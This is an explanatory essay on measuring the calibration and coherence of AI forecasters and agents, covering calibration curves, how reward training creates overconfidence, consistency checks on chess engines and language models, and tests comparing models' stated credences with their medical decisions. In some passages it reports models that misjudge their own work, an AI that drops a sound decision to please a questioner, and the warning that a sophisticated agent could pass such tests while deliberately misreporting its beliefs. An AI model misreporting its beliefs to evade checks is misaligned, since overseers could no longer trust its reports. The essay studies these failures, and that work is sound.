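A calibration curve could show how well calibrated AI systems are compared with people. It plots how often events happened against the probability the forecaster gave them, so a perfectly calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. The Forecasting Research Institute's July announcement and Metaculus's spring analysis both rank forecasters by overall scores, without including a calibration curve. One difficulty in measuring calibration is that the standard ways of separating it from the rest of the Brier score were designed for repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous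 forecasting tournaments*, explain that these methods don't transfer easily to tournaments that mix topics such as elections and epidemics, or that let forecasters update their predictions.

Metaculus plotted a calibration curve for its Pros after the first tournament in 2024. According to *Can AI Outpredict Humans?*, the bots' five best results against the Pros all came on questions where the Pros had been confident and wrong, with forecasts above 89 per cent or below 11. This raised the question of whether the Pros were systematically overconfident, but we can't tell from five questions picked because the Pros did badly on them. The Pros generally made bolder forecasts than the bots, which tended to stay nearer 50 per cent. Ben was perfectly calibrated when he gave rain a probability of 0.5 every day, but such caution can also be bad calibration, depending on how much the forecaster knows.

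Indirect evidence suggests that the bots of early 2025 were somewhat miscalibrated. A standard statistical correction, which stretches or shrinks all of a bot's probabilities by the same rule, improved their Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by an average of 0.016, about as much as the best models on ForecastBench were then improving in a year. For newer systems, we have mainly the impressions of people who work with them. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen wrote in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, August 2026) that AI agents are sometimes too confident in their reasoning and sometimes misapply probability, though he added that people do this too.

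### How sure AI systems are of their own work

Calibration is easier to measure when an AI states its confidence in thousands of answers that someone can check. *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared several chatbots with people on tasks that included trivia, predicting football results and recognizing sketches. Both groups tended to be overconfident, and overall the chatbots judged their own performance about as accurately as the people did. But after finishing a task, people who had done badly usually lowered their estimates, while the chatbots often didn't. Google's Gemini recognized fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, and afterwards estimated that it had recognized more than 14.

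These were older chatbots, and recognizing sketches is a strange test for a system built mainly around text. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) studied something closer to the work people now give AI agents, by asking models to predict whether they would succeed at programming tasks. Every model was overconfident. Most could tell easier tasks from harder ones to some extent, but newer and larger models were not generally better at it. On tasks with many steps, several leading models became more overconfident as they went along. Only some models learned to be more careful after failing.

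Barkan and colleagues also let models choose whether to attempt tasks when failure was costly. The models' choices were fairly rational, and close to coherent, given their own estimates of success. But those estimates were too high, so the models took on work they should have refused and lost money. Someone who assumed that the models judged their own abilities accurately would have had to conclude that they didn't mind failing.

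Judging its own work is a different skill for an AI from forecasting elections, and it could improve at one without improving at the other. Bots in forecasting tournaments can average the opinions of several models, look up how often similar events happened before, and start from a market price. An agent halfway through a programming task has none of these aids unless someone supplies them. These results are consistent with Hua's worry that an AI could forecast the world well and still misjudge its own work, though nobody has tested the best forecasting systems of 2026 on both skills.

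### How training can spoil calibration

Language models first learn to predict the next word of a text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next. Suppose that in some context the next word is "Paris" 70 per cent of the time. A model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.61, while one that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of about 0.76. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, which makes this a proper scoring rule, like the Brier score. The first stage of training therefore pushes a model towards calibration. But the model learns to match the frequency of words in text, so if most writers repeat a myth, a perfectly calibrated predictor of text will repeat it too.

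Later training often rewards whole answers, with a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.7 to A being the right answer and 0.3 to B. If it answers A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent of the time, it will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 per cent of the time. If it always answers A, it will be right 70 per cent of the time. The reward therefore pushes the probability of *saying* A towards 1, even though the chance that A is right hasn't changed. An observer who reads the model's output probabilities as credences will then find it badly overconfident. The model's internal states may still carry the information that A was only 70 per cent likely, but the reward doesn't encourage it to output this.

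In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI grouped the model's answers to multiple-choice exam questions by confidence and measured the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of answers that were right. The gap was 0.7 percentage points before post-training and 7.4 percentage points afterwards.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models keep hallucinating because of how people grade them. Most popular tests give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, so a model that guesses when unsure will outrank an otherwise identical one that abstains. They suggest telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold, and deducting enough points for errors to make this the best policy. With a threshold of 75 per cent, a right answer gains one point and a wrong one loses three, so guessing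 raises the model's expected score only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

Training can also reward a model directly for stating its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had a small model state its confidence with each answer. It received 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. A model with a 0.7 chance of being right can expect a reward of 0.49 if it states a confidence of 0.7, but only 0.40 if it claims to be certain. It still gains by choosing the likelier answer, because the expected reward for a model that states its confidence accurately is the square of its chance of being right.

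| Training, tested on questions that combine several facts | Correct answers | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 |

On mathematics problems, the error fell from 0.26 to 0.10. So this kind of training doesn't inevitably cause overconfidence, and removing most of it reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point here. Some of the benefit carried over to kinds of question the model hadn't trained on. But the method only works if someone knows which answers were right, so it can't directly correct an AI's confidence in a plan that will take ten years to succeed or fail.

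### Where AI is better than people, and which people

The evidence that AI forecasts are more accurate than human ones is strongest for ordinary members of the public. By October 2025 the median public forecast had fallen from second place on ForecastBench to 22nd, behind several AI models. AI systems are probably also more accurate than individual superforecasters on short-range questions about published data, at least as the superforecasters performed in 2024. On broader questions about world events a few months ahead, the best specialized systems are roughly as accurate as professionals. Nobody has shown that these systems reliably beat a busy prediction market.

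AI systems look less promising on other kinds of forecast. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested them on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. They have probably improved since, but the experts consulted still thought they were worse than top superforecasters. Forecasts over decades remain almost untested because few people want to wait for the results.

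Human and AI forecasters have also repeatedly underestimated progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026 they put the chance that an AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year at only 5 per cent. These problems are a famous set of unsolved questions in mathematics. Astral Codex Ten counts this forecast among their failures, but mentions the defence that such errors may all stem from one mistake about the overall speed of progress. When all of a forecaster's answers depend on one fact, as they did for Kadane and Lichtenstein's forecaster with the old atlas, a hundred wrong answers are hardly more evidence of bad calibration than one.

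AI systems may also have little room to do much better than people. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would never meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, the best AI systems will forecast elections and wars about as well as the best human teams, however capable AI becomes at other things.

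No tournament has yet shown that AI systems are better calibrated than superforecasters or professionals. The models tested in 2025 were overconfident when predicting their own success, and some were worse than people at learning from their failures.

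## What an apparent coherence violation shows when the AI may know more than we do

An AI can match good human forecasters on some subjects and still misjudge its own work. So when an AI looks inconsistent, an observer can't assume either that it knows something we don't or that it has made a mistake. In the example of the two warehouses with identical stock, the AI pays for a night guard at the first but not at the second. Before calling this incoherent, the owner needs to know what else could explain it and how often such explanations turn out to be right.

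### Six explanations for one odd decision

Suppose the guard costs $100 a night. The AI may have made a mistake. Perhaps it expects a guard to prevent $150 of theft a night at either warehouse, but it refused the second request to save money because it had just paid a large bill. By its own estimates, it is losing $50 a night.

The AI may have made a mistake that hardly matters. If it expects a guard to prevent $100.02 of theft at either warehouse, refusing one costs it two cents a night, and finding the error could cost more than that in computing time. The mistake is still a coherence violation, but it will probably persist.

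The AI may know that burglars are targeting the first street. If so, it has made no mistake, and the owner would have done the same with the same information.

The AI may also distinguish between outcomes that the owner treats as identical. If a couple live above the first warehouse, the AI may rank a break-in there as worse, even though the stock is worth the same.

An unusual prior could also explain the AI's choice. Suppose the AI began almost certain that burglars go through a town's streets in alphabetical order, and last night they were on the street alphabetically just before the first warehouse's. The owner would find this belief absurd, but the AI's choice maximizes expected utility under its own credences.

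Finally, the AI may not act on the credences it states. It might tell the owner that the chance of a burglary is 1 per cent at each warehouse, but choose as if it were 3 per cent at the first. Its statements then contradict its choices, but the credences behind those choices may be coherent.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gives an example of this last kind of puzzle. A model says that an event has a 60 per cent chance of happening, then refuses a bet that wins $2 if the event happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. At 60 per cent, the bet gains 80 cents on average. An agent that cared only about average winnings would refuse it only if its credence was below one third, so perhaps the model didn't mean the 60 per cent. But the model could also mean it and dislike risk. Refusing makes sense at 60 per cent if losing $1 is more than one and a half times as bad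 as winning $2 is good.

An observer who knows the outcomes of enough cases can sometimes show that a stated credence leaves something out. Suppose an AI assigns each of 100 patients a 0.3 probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 50 and rules it out in the other 50.

| AI's decision | Patients | Turned out to have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnoses the disease | 50 | 24 |
| Rules it out | 50 | 6 |
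| Total | 100 | 30 |

The stated credence of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, but the AI knows more than it says, because its decisions separate the sick patients from the healthy ones and its stated credences don't. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, built a test on this idea. Every model they tried failed it to some extent, though the strongest failed only slightly. The observer doesn't need to know what the AI wants, but the test does assume that the AI values a decision by the patient's actual condition and not by which patient it is. Without that assumption, any behaviour would pass.

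The owner of the warehouses has only one decision as evidence, but can still investigate. The police will know about burglaries, and the couple upstairs may move out. The owner can also show the AI both decisions side by side. An AI that made a careless mistake will probably correct it, and one that knows about the burglars can say so. Neither reply is conclusive, because an AI trained to please people might abandon a sound decision when someone questions it.

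### How often an apparent violation is real

Without investigating, the owner has to rely on how common each explanation is. Nobody has measured this, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose an observer checks 10,000 of an AI's decisions. One per cent contain a real violation, and the observer notices 90 per cent of those. The observer also mistakes some sound decisions for violations, because of missing information or another of the reasons above.

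| | Misreads 5% of sound decisions | Misreads 0.1% of sound decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Real violations noticed | 90 | 90 |
| Sound decisions misread | 495 | about 10 |
| All apparent violations | 585 | about 100 |
| Chance that an apparent violation is real | about 15% | about 90% |

When the observer misreads 5 per cent of sound decisions, an incoherent decision is 18 times as likely as a sound one to look like a violation. But sound decisions are 99 times as common, so most apparent violations are false alarms. Even if the observer noticed all 100 real violations, the chance that an apparent violation is real would rise only from 15 to 17 per cent. A second observer won't help either if neither has heard about the burglars.

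A more capable AI could make the problem worse by making fewer real mistakes and by acting more often on things the observer doesn't know. If real violations fell to 0.1 per cent of decisions and the misreading rate rose to 10 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of apparent violations would be real.

People already make this kind of judgement about familiar systems. A commenter on Arbital's article about efficiency suggested that when Google Maps seems to be telling you to do something stupid, there is about a 40 per cent chance that it really is. With the noticing and misreading rates in the first column, that estimate would be right if about 3.6 per cent of its routes were bad.

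Counting apparent violations across many decisions can reveal incoherence only if the observer knows very precisely how often they misread the AI. If they misread 5 per cent of 10,000 decisions, they would expect about 500 apparent violations from a perfectly coherent AI, and 585 would be hard to attribute to chance. But if they actually misread 5.85 per cent, a perfectly coherent AI could have produced the same total. An observer who doesn't know what the AI knows is unlikely to know how often that ignorance misleads them.

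### What the observer has to assume

How often an observer misreads an inconsistency depends heavily on what kind it is, because some kinds leave much less room for innocent explanations.

| What looks inconsistent | What the observer must assume about the AI's beliefs | What else the observer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in logically related claims, stated at one time | Nothing about their quality | The AI meant its answers and understood the questions as the observer did |
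| Credences in one claim at different times | What the AI learned in between, and how it interpreted that | The AI meant its answers |
| Choices | What the AI believed when it chose | What the AI wants, and which outcomes it treats as the same |

Someone who is more confident that a train will be late and full than that it will be late has broken the conjunction rule. No extra information could justify the two credences, and no coherent prior could produce them. An observer can recognize the incoherence without knowing the truth. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) points out that we don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is odd or even, but we know that it is one or the other. An AI that gave each possibility a credence of 0.7 would therefore be incoherent.

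A misreading rate of 0.1 per cent seems most achievable here, but an observer could still go wrong. The AI might take "the train will be late" to mean "late but not full". It might also miss the logical connection between two claims, in which case the violation is real but is weak evidence about its judgement. The two answers also have to come from the same state of mind. When Smolin and Wilder had two models think about the same case several times, about half of the variation in the models' stated probabilities came from which line of reasoning the model happened to follow. Answers from separate conversations may therefore conflict even if the model never held both credences at once, so it is safer to ask for both in a single reply.

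Hofweber and colleagues point out that people often contradict one another in writing, so a language model that gives contradictory answers may have learned its training text faithfully. The answers are still incoherent, but the fault may lie in what the model was trained to do rather than in how well it does it. They also propose measuring a model's credence in a claim by how likely it is to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked about it, but acknowledge that this wouldn't work for a model that had learned to lie.

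Credences that change over time are harder to judge. An AI that goes from 0.8 to 0.3 overnight may have received new evidence. But an agent that updates by conditionalization must expect its future credence to equal its current one on average, which is called the martingale property. If its credence is 0.6 today and it expects an average of 0.7 tomorrow, it already has reason to move to 0.7. *Martingale Score* (2025) turns this property into a test by checking whether an AI's earlier credence predicts which way that credence will move next. For example, if high credences tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, whatever the evidence, the AI may be entrenching its first opinion.

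A related test measures how much credences move, regardless of direction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains that a Bayesian's credences should move, on average, only as much as their uncertainty falls. We measure movement by adding up the squared changes, and uncertainty by multiplying the credence by one minus itself. Going from 0.5 to certainty reduces uncertainty by 0.25. Suppose an AI's credence instead goes from 0.5 to 0.9, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and then 1. Its total movement is 2.27, about nine times the reduction in uncertainty. Conflicting news could explain this once, but if the AI's credences swing like this on most questions, it is probably overreacting.

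Imprecise answers can produce the same result. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) shows that random errors in reading an agent's beliefs add to its measured movement at every step. Suppose an AI's credence stays at 0.5, but the number it reports is typically off by 0.05 in either direction. After 50 steps, its measured movement will be about 0.25, as much as we would expect if it had gone from even odds to certainty.

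The deeper problem is that these tests assume the AI has accurate expectations about the evidence it will see. Suppose an AI believes that a supplier's delays are isolated accidents, when the supplier is slowly going bankrupt. Each late delivery surprises it, and its credence that the next one will be on time keeps falling. We could predict the direction of every update, yet the AI may be conditionalizing perfectly from a bad prior. Molavi (2021) argues in *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* that unless we assume the agent's prior is objectively correct, Bayesian rationality places essentially no testable restrictions on how its beliefs change.

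For questions with a few possible answers, almost any change in credence is consistent with Bayesian updating, as long as the prior ruled none of the answers out. Suppose an AI's credence that a bridge is safe rises from 0.5 to 0.9 when it hears that the bridge was painted green. It may have thought green and grey paint equally likely, and that green would mean a 0.9 chance of safety and grey a 0.1 chance. These average to 0.5, its original credence, so the change is consistent with Bayesian updating. Molavi (2025), in *Misspecified Bayesianism*, found an exception for quantities with no upper limit, where some changes give extreme values more weight than any Bayesian could.

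An AI may also interpret evidence differently from us because it doesn't trust the evidence. If we tell it that a test is right 90 per cent of the time, and a positive result raises its credence only from 0.5 to 0.7, it seems to update too little. But it may think the test is right only 70 per cent of the time, and it may be correct. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) studies how the updates of an agent with such doubts differ from those of an agent that accepts the stated reliability.

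An observer has to assume the most when judging coherence from choices. De Oliveira and Lamba say their test jointly checks whether the agent is a Bayesian and whether it has a particular utility function, so if the agent fails, either assumption could be wrong. *Dynamic Choices and Common Learning* (2021) argues that a finite record of choices can't test Bayesian updating in isolation, because Bayesian updating could have produced any beliefs that would explain the choices. When an agent pays twice at the Allais switch, its beliefs could explain the payments if it trusts the operator, and its utility function could explain them if it dreads regret.

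An observer can still ask how large a misperception would explain the AI's apparent incoherence. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) measures how far an agent's choices are from maximizing expected utility, and interprets this distance as the amount by which the agent would have to misperceive prices. If the AI's decisions about the guards make sense only if it misread a $100 invoice as $150, the owner can reasonably reject that explanation, but not if a misreading of a few cents would be enough. The observer has to decide in advance how much misreading is plausible, though, and any choices can be explained if the limit is set high enough.

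### How the assumption of better beliefs can become circular

Assuming that the AI has better beliefs than ours would rule out many of these excuses, such as that it believes burglars choose warehouses alphabetically. But it makes another excuse too easy. Whenever the AI does something odd, we can say that it must know something we don't. If nobody robs the first warehouse, we can say the guard must have scared the burglars off. If they rob the second, we can say the AI must have weighed that risk correctly and been unlucky. If it loses money for a year, we can say it may not have been trying to make money. An observer who reasons like this can't discover that the AI has bad beliefs, because they interpret everything it does by assuming that its beliefs are good.

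The observer has then made the same mistake as the AI at the parking meter. Someone who gives zero credence to the AI's beliefs being worse than ours will keep finding new explanations for as long as the AI keeps failing. A starting credence of 0.99 that its beliefs are better still lets the observer recover, but only by looking at evidence that is more likely if they are worse. If the AI makes ten independent forecasting errors, each twice as likely if its beliefs are worse than ours, the observer's credence should fall from 0.99 to about 0.09. Ten strange decisions that the observer would have expected just as often from a better-informed AI shouldn't change it.

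So the assumption is useful only if it makes predictions that could fail. Suppose Yudkowsky's paperclip-making AI follows a plan that looks worse than ours. We could say that our plan had a hidden flaw or that the AI's plan was better than it looked, though Yudkowsky doesn't want us to use these excuses too readily. But we can also count the paperclips. If the AI repeatedly makes fewer than our plan would have produced, neither excuse can defend the claim that it is efficient.

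We can sometimes tell that an AI's beliefs aren't better than ours before we learn the outcome. If an AI is epistemically efficient relative to us, we can't predict which way its estimates will move. Suppose we expected tomorrow's estimate to be higher than today's, and we trusted tomorrow's estimate. Then we would already think today's was too low, which efficiency rules out. The AI dealing with the failing supplier may be coherent, but its predictable updates show that it isn't efficient relative to us about deliveries. Tests of updating therefore provide better evidence against the assumption that an AI's beliefs are superior to ours than against its coherence.

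A milder circularity is harder to avoid. The philosopher Donald Davidson argued that we can't make sense of someone as having beliefs unless we assume that most of them are true and fit together. If an AI's answers constantly contradicted one another, we might do better to say that it had no beliefs than that it had contradictory ones. An observer can therefore recognize a violation only in an AI that is mostly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein limit how much we should assume. When we meet a speaker of an unknown language, we assume that they are right about whether it is raining, but not about monetary policy. An observer could likewise assume that an AI is right about simple, settled matters without assuming that it is right about burglars.

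### What evidence would justify the assumption

The best evidence that an AI's beliefs are at least as good as ours is a scored record in the same domain, on questions where we also wrote down our own answers. The most useful cases are those where we disagreed. Suppose the AI gave each of 100 deliveries a 0.3 chance of being late, and the owner would have said 0.5. If 31 were late, the owner's corrections would have raised the AI's Brier score from about 0.21 to 0.25, making it worse. The owner then has a good reason to doubt the next such correction, and this reason doesn't come from assuming that the AI knows best. (A hundred deliveries are too few to show that 0.3 was better than 0.35.)

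The owner has to record the disagreements before learning the results, or it will be too easy to remember only the ones the AI was right about. The questions also have to resemble the decision that looks odd. If an AI copied its forecasts from a prediction market, their accuracy doesn't show how well it forecasts when there is no market, just as KataGo's ordinary games didn't reveal its weakness with rings.

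Even a perfect record justifies only part of what the owner might want to assume. It makes a strange prior about deliveries unlikely and raises the chance that the AI knows something when it acts oddly. But it doesn't show whether the AI minds a break-in more where people live upstairs, or whether it is honest when nobody will check. Yamin and colleagues warn that a sophisticated agent could pass their tests while deliberately misreporting its beliefs. Misreporting would be even easier on questions that never get an answer.

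We can't score answers to many of the questions that matter most, such as Herrmann and Levinstein's examples of whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct and whether climate change will cause a global recession by 2050. They suggest that an observer could look inside a model for a single representation of truth that it uses in every domain, a property they call uniformity. If researchers could find this representation using settled questions, they could then use it to read the model's beliefs about unsettled ones. The evidence so far is mildly discouraging, since even statements about cities seem to need different methods depending on whether they are phrased positively or negatively. Even if the approach worked, we would learn what the model believes about a recession by 2050 but still not know whether it is right.

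To decide how far an AI's record applies to new questions, an observer has to ask why the AI did well. If it predicts late deliveries by combining traffic reports with the supplier's history, and it has the same kind of information about another supplier, its record probably applies almost completely. The record applies less well to burglaries, which are rarer and involve people trying to be unpredictable. It may be of very little use in deciding whether to sign a ten-year lease, because the AI has never learned how such a decision turned out.

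The owner can include this judgement in the calculation. Suppose that 1 per cent of an AI's decisions about deliveries, where it has had plenty of feedback, are real violations, compared with 10 per cent of its decisions about leases. If the owner still notices 90 per cent of real violations and misreads 5 per cent of sound decisions, an apparent violation is real about 15 per cent of the time for deliveries and about 67 per cent of the time for leases. The owner should therefore be much quicker to suspect a mistake in a lease decision than in a delivery decision, unless the AI also knows so much more about leases that the owner misreads those decisions more often.

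## Tests of coherence that need no right answers

A consistency check compares an AI's answers only with one another. Nobody can score an AI's forecasts about a ten-year lease until the ten years are over, but the owner can ask today how likely the rent is to double within five years and within ten. If the first answer is higher, at least one of the two is wrong, and the owner can see this without knowing future rents.

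### Chess positions, sports records and bail

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed using such checks to find mistakes in systems that know more than the people testing them. The tester needs a rule that the true answers to several questions must satisfy. If an AI's answers break the rule, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

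They began with chess, where programs are already far better than people. Leela Chess Zero rates each position from −1, a certain loss, to 1, a certain win. A beginner can't judge these ratings but knows that some should match. If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change either player's prospects. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position makes no difference. Swapping the two sides gives the same game with the colours reversed. And if the program plays the move it recommends, its rating of the position should stay roughly the same.

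| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differed by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68 per cent chance of winning and recommended a rook move. Once Black had played it, Leela put the chance at zero, because the move allowed a checkmate. Random sampling understates how common such failures are. Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many when they used a program that deliberately searched for them, much as the KataGo researchers found weaknesses that had not shown up in ordinary games.

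A beginner who sees Leela rate a position at 0.6 and its reflection at 0.1 knows that the 0.5 difference is an error. So Leela isn't epistemically efficient relative to the beginner about that difference, even though the beginner doesn't know which rating to correct.

Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events years ahead. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and called it strong if it exceeded 0.2.

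| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5 | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The third check included sports records, such as the men's 100-metre world record, which can't be slower in 2036 than in 2032. The last check used the fact that the probability of A given B times the probability of B must equal the probability of B given A times the probability of A.

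The third experiment was about law. GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from a real dataset, and then decided again after the researchers had made each suspect's record better or worse. In 78 cases it refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. We can tell that these decisions are inconsistent without knowing which suspects deserved bail. Another model, trained to predict whether a case involved a human rights violation, reversed half of its findings of "no violation" when the researchers reworded the fact it gave most weight to.

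All of these checks assume that the tester's rule is sound. A reworded question may not mean quite the same thing, so the researchers checked the rewordings by hand. The forecasting checks also assume that the answers don't affect the events. If we ask an AI whether a project will fail, and cancel the project because its answers conflict, the forecasts have affected the outcome they were predicting. This could matter a great deal for an AI whose advice people follow.

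### Incoherence measured as a trader's profit

Each of these checks has its own scale, so we can't say whether a failure on negation is worse than a failure on Bayes' rule. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) puts them all on one scale by calculating how much money a trader could make from each failure.

The trader treats the AI's credences as prices. If the AI would trade any number of tickets at those prices, even a tiny inconsistency would allow unlimited profit, so the profit couldn't show how inconsistent the AI was. Paleka and colleagues therefore imagine a market maker that changes its price as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a claim from p to q gains ln q − ln p if the claim is true, and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. Either amount can be negative. The arbitrage measure is the largest profit the trader can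 guarantee regardless of which claims are true.

Suppose an AI has credence 0.4 that the train will be late, but 0.6 that it will be late and full. The trader moves both prices to 0.5.

| Trader's gain or loss | Late and full | Late but not full | Not late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises "late" from 0.4 to 0.5 | +0.223 | +0.223 | −0.182 |
| Lowers "late and full" from 0.6 to 0.5 | −0.182 | +0.223 | +0.223 |
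| Total | +0.041 | +0.446 | +0.041 |

No other prices guarantee more, so the AI's score is 0.041. This is accuracy dominance again, with a logarithmic penalty in place of squared error. Credences of 0.4 and 0.5, which the calibrated train forecaster had on odd days, would score about 0.010, as would credences of 0.5 in an event and 0.6 in its negation. Paleka and colleagues set the threshold between passing and failing at about this score.

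The same error gets a higher score when credences are near 0 or 1. Credences of 0.5 in an event and 0.6 in its negation miss a total of 1 by 0.1, and so do credences of 0.89 and 0.01. But the second pair scores about 0.057, nearly six times as high as the first. A credence of 0.89 in the event implies 0.11 in its negation, which is eleven times the stated 0.01, and a trader can profit from that difference.

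Paleka and colleagues applied ten checks to a range of language models. They used questions whose answers were already known so they could compare each model's inconsistency with its Brier score. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate.

| Check, scored by arbitrage | Questions from prediction platforms | Questions made from news articles |
|---|---|---|
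| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| "A and B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| "A or B" lies within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

An alternative measure, based on how far the answers stray from what random sampling error would explain, gave overall correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

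The check on conditional probabilities did best, perhaps partly because it is hard to pass by being vague. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything passes the negation check and both checks on limits, but fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5.

These correlations don't show that consistency makes a forecaster accurate, because better models tend to be better at both. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with their Brier scores, at 0.55 for the platform questions and 0.38 for the news questions. Consistency predicted Brier scores better than the exam did, but only slightly better on the arbitrage measure. The researchers also acknowledge that they tested only a limited set of forecasters.

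They also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program took a question, generated related ones, put them all to GPT-4o mini, and replaced its answers with the prices that the trader would have chosen. This made the forecasts more consistent on whichever check the program used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other checks or more accurate. This doesn't contradict accuracy dominance, because the theorem guarantees a better total over a whole set of related answers, not a better answer to the original question.

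Fluri and colleagues had seen something similar when they told GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both. The rate of strong violations fell from 10.9 to 2.9 per cent on negation but rose from 12.5 to 17.3 per cent on rewording.

Paleka and colleagues asked the model each question separately, so a trader could profit from two conflicting answers even if the model never held both credences at once.

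We can already run these checks on questions that nobody can score yet, such as the 3,000 that Paleka and colleagues published about events up to 2028.

### Whether a stated credence could lie behind a decision

An AI could pass all these checks and then ignore its stated credences when it acts. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents*, therefore collected both credences and decisions. They gave a model the same patient's details in two separate conversations. In one they asked for the probability of a disease, and in the other they asked the model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer. They then tested whether any rational agent, whatever its preferences, could hold those credences and make those decisions.

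They tested GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. Two of the medical tasks used real records, one for heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two, on children with a fever and on crying babies, used simulated patients drawn from probability models that a paediatrics expert had built. They gave each model 200 cases per task, five times each.

**Conditional independence.** In the earlier example, 100 patients all got a credence of 0.3. Suppose the AI treats missing a disease as ten times as bad as raising a false alarm. A patient then affects its decision whether to diagnose her only through its credence that she is ill. It may be a little erratic, diagnosing one patient and not another with the same credence, but this variation can't be related to which of them is ill. The same is true whatever utilities the AI has for right and wrong decisions, and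 even if it exaggerates small probabilities, as people often do. So if the AI diagnoses sick patients more often than healthy ones with the same stated credence, no such utilities can explain it.

Unlike the other checks, this one needs right answers, because someone has to find out who was ill. An AI can still pass it with inaccurate credences. For example, an AI that gave 0.9 to patients with a real risk of 0.3 would pass if it consistently acted on the 0.9. When Yamin and colleagues recalibrated the stated credences, the results didn't change.

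All 16 combinations of AI model and task failed the test. To measure how badly, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the AI's decision from its stated credence, then added whether the patient was really ill as an input. This reduced the prediction error by between 0 and 23 per cent.

An AI might reasonably weigh mistakes differently for different patients, for example by being more cautious with the elderly. To rule out this explanation, the researchers repeated the comparison with the patient's details included on both sides.

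| Reduction in prediction error, allowing for the patient's details | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 13.05% | 4.88% | 9.45% | 0.00%* |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 3.82% | 9.25% | 2.27% | 0.43%* |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.02%* | 2.83% | 4.75% | −0.26%* |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2.03% | 2.66% | 15.83% | 0.01% |

\* Not statistically significant.

A significant gap remained in 12 of the 16 cases, though in one of the 12 it was only 0.01%. This remaining gap is harder to interpret than the original failure, because the AI saw only the patient's details and never the true diagnosis. A statistical model that made full use of those details to predict the AI's decisions should have gained nothing from also being given the diagnosis. Part of the gap may therefore come from the statistical model not making full use of the details, rather than from inconsistency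 in the AI.

**Monotonicity.** As an AI's credence in a disease rises, it should become more willing to diagnose it. Suppose again that missing the disease is a loss of 10 and a false alarm is a loss of 1. At a credence of p, ruling the disease out has an expected loss of 10p and diagnosing it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the advantage of diagnosing is 11p − 1. Other losses would change the slope of this line and where it crosses zero, but it would still be straight, so the advantage can't rise and then fall. If an AI diagnoses half of the patients for whom its credence is about 0.4, but only a third of those for whom it is about 0.7, no utilities will explain its choices.

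GPT-5 with high reasoning had no significant failures on any task. When the choice was between diagnosing and ruling out a disease, the other models had none either, except that Llama failed in half of the comparisons on diabetes. Most of the remaining failures involved deferring. For example, when DeepSeek and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning chose between deferring and ruling out a disease in the fever task, 30 per cent of the comparisons went significantly the wrong way. Comparisons that involve deferring need a further assumption, that removing a third option wouldn't change how often the AI prefers one of the remaining two to the other.

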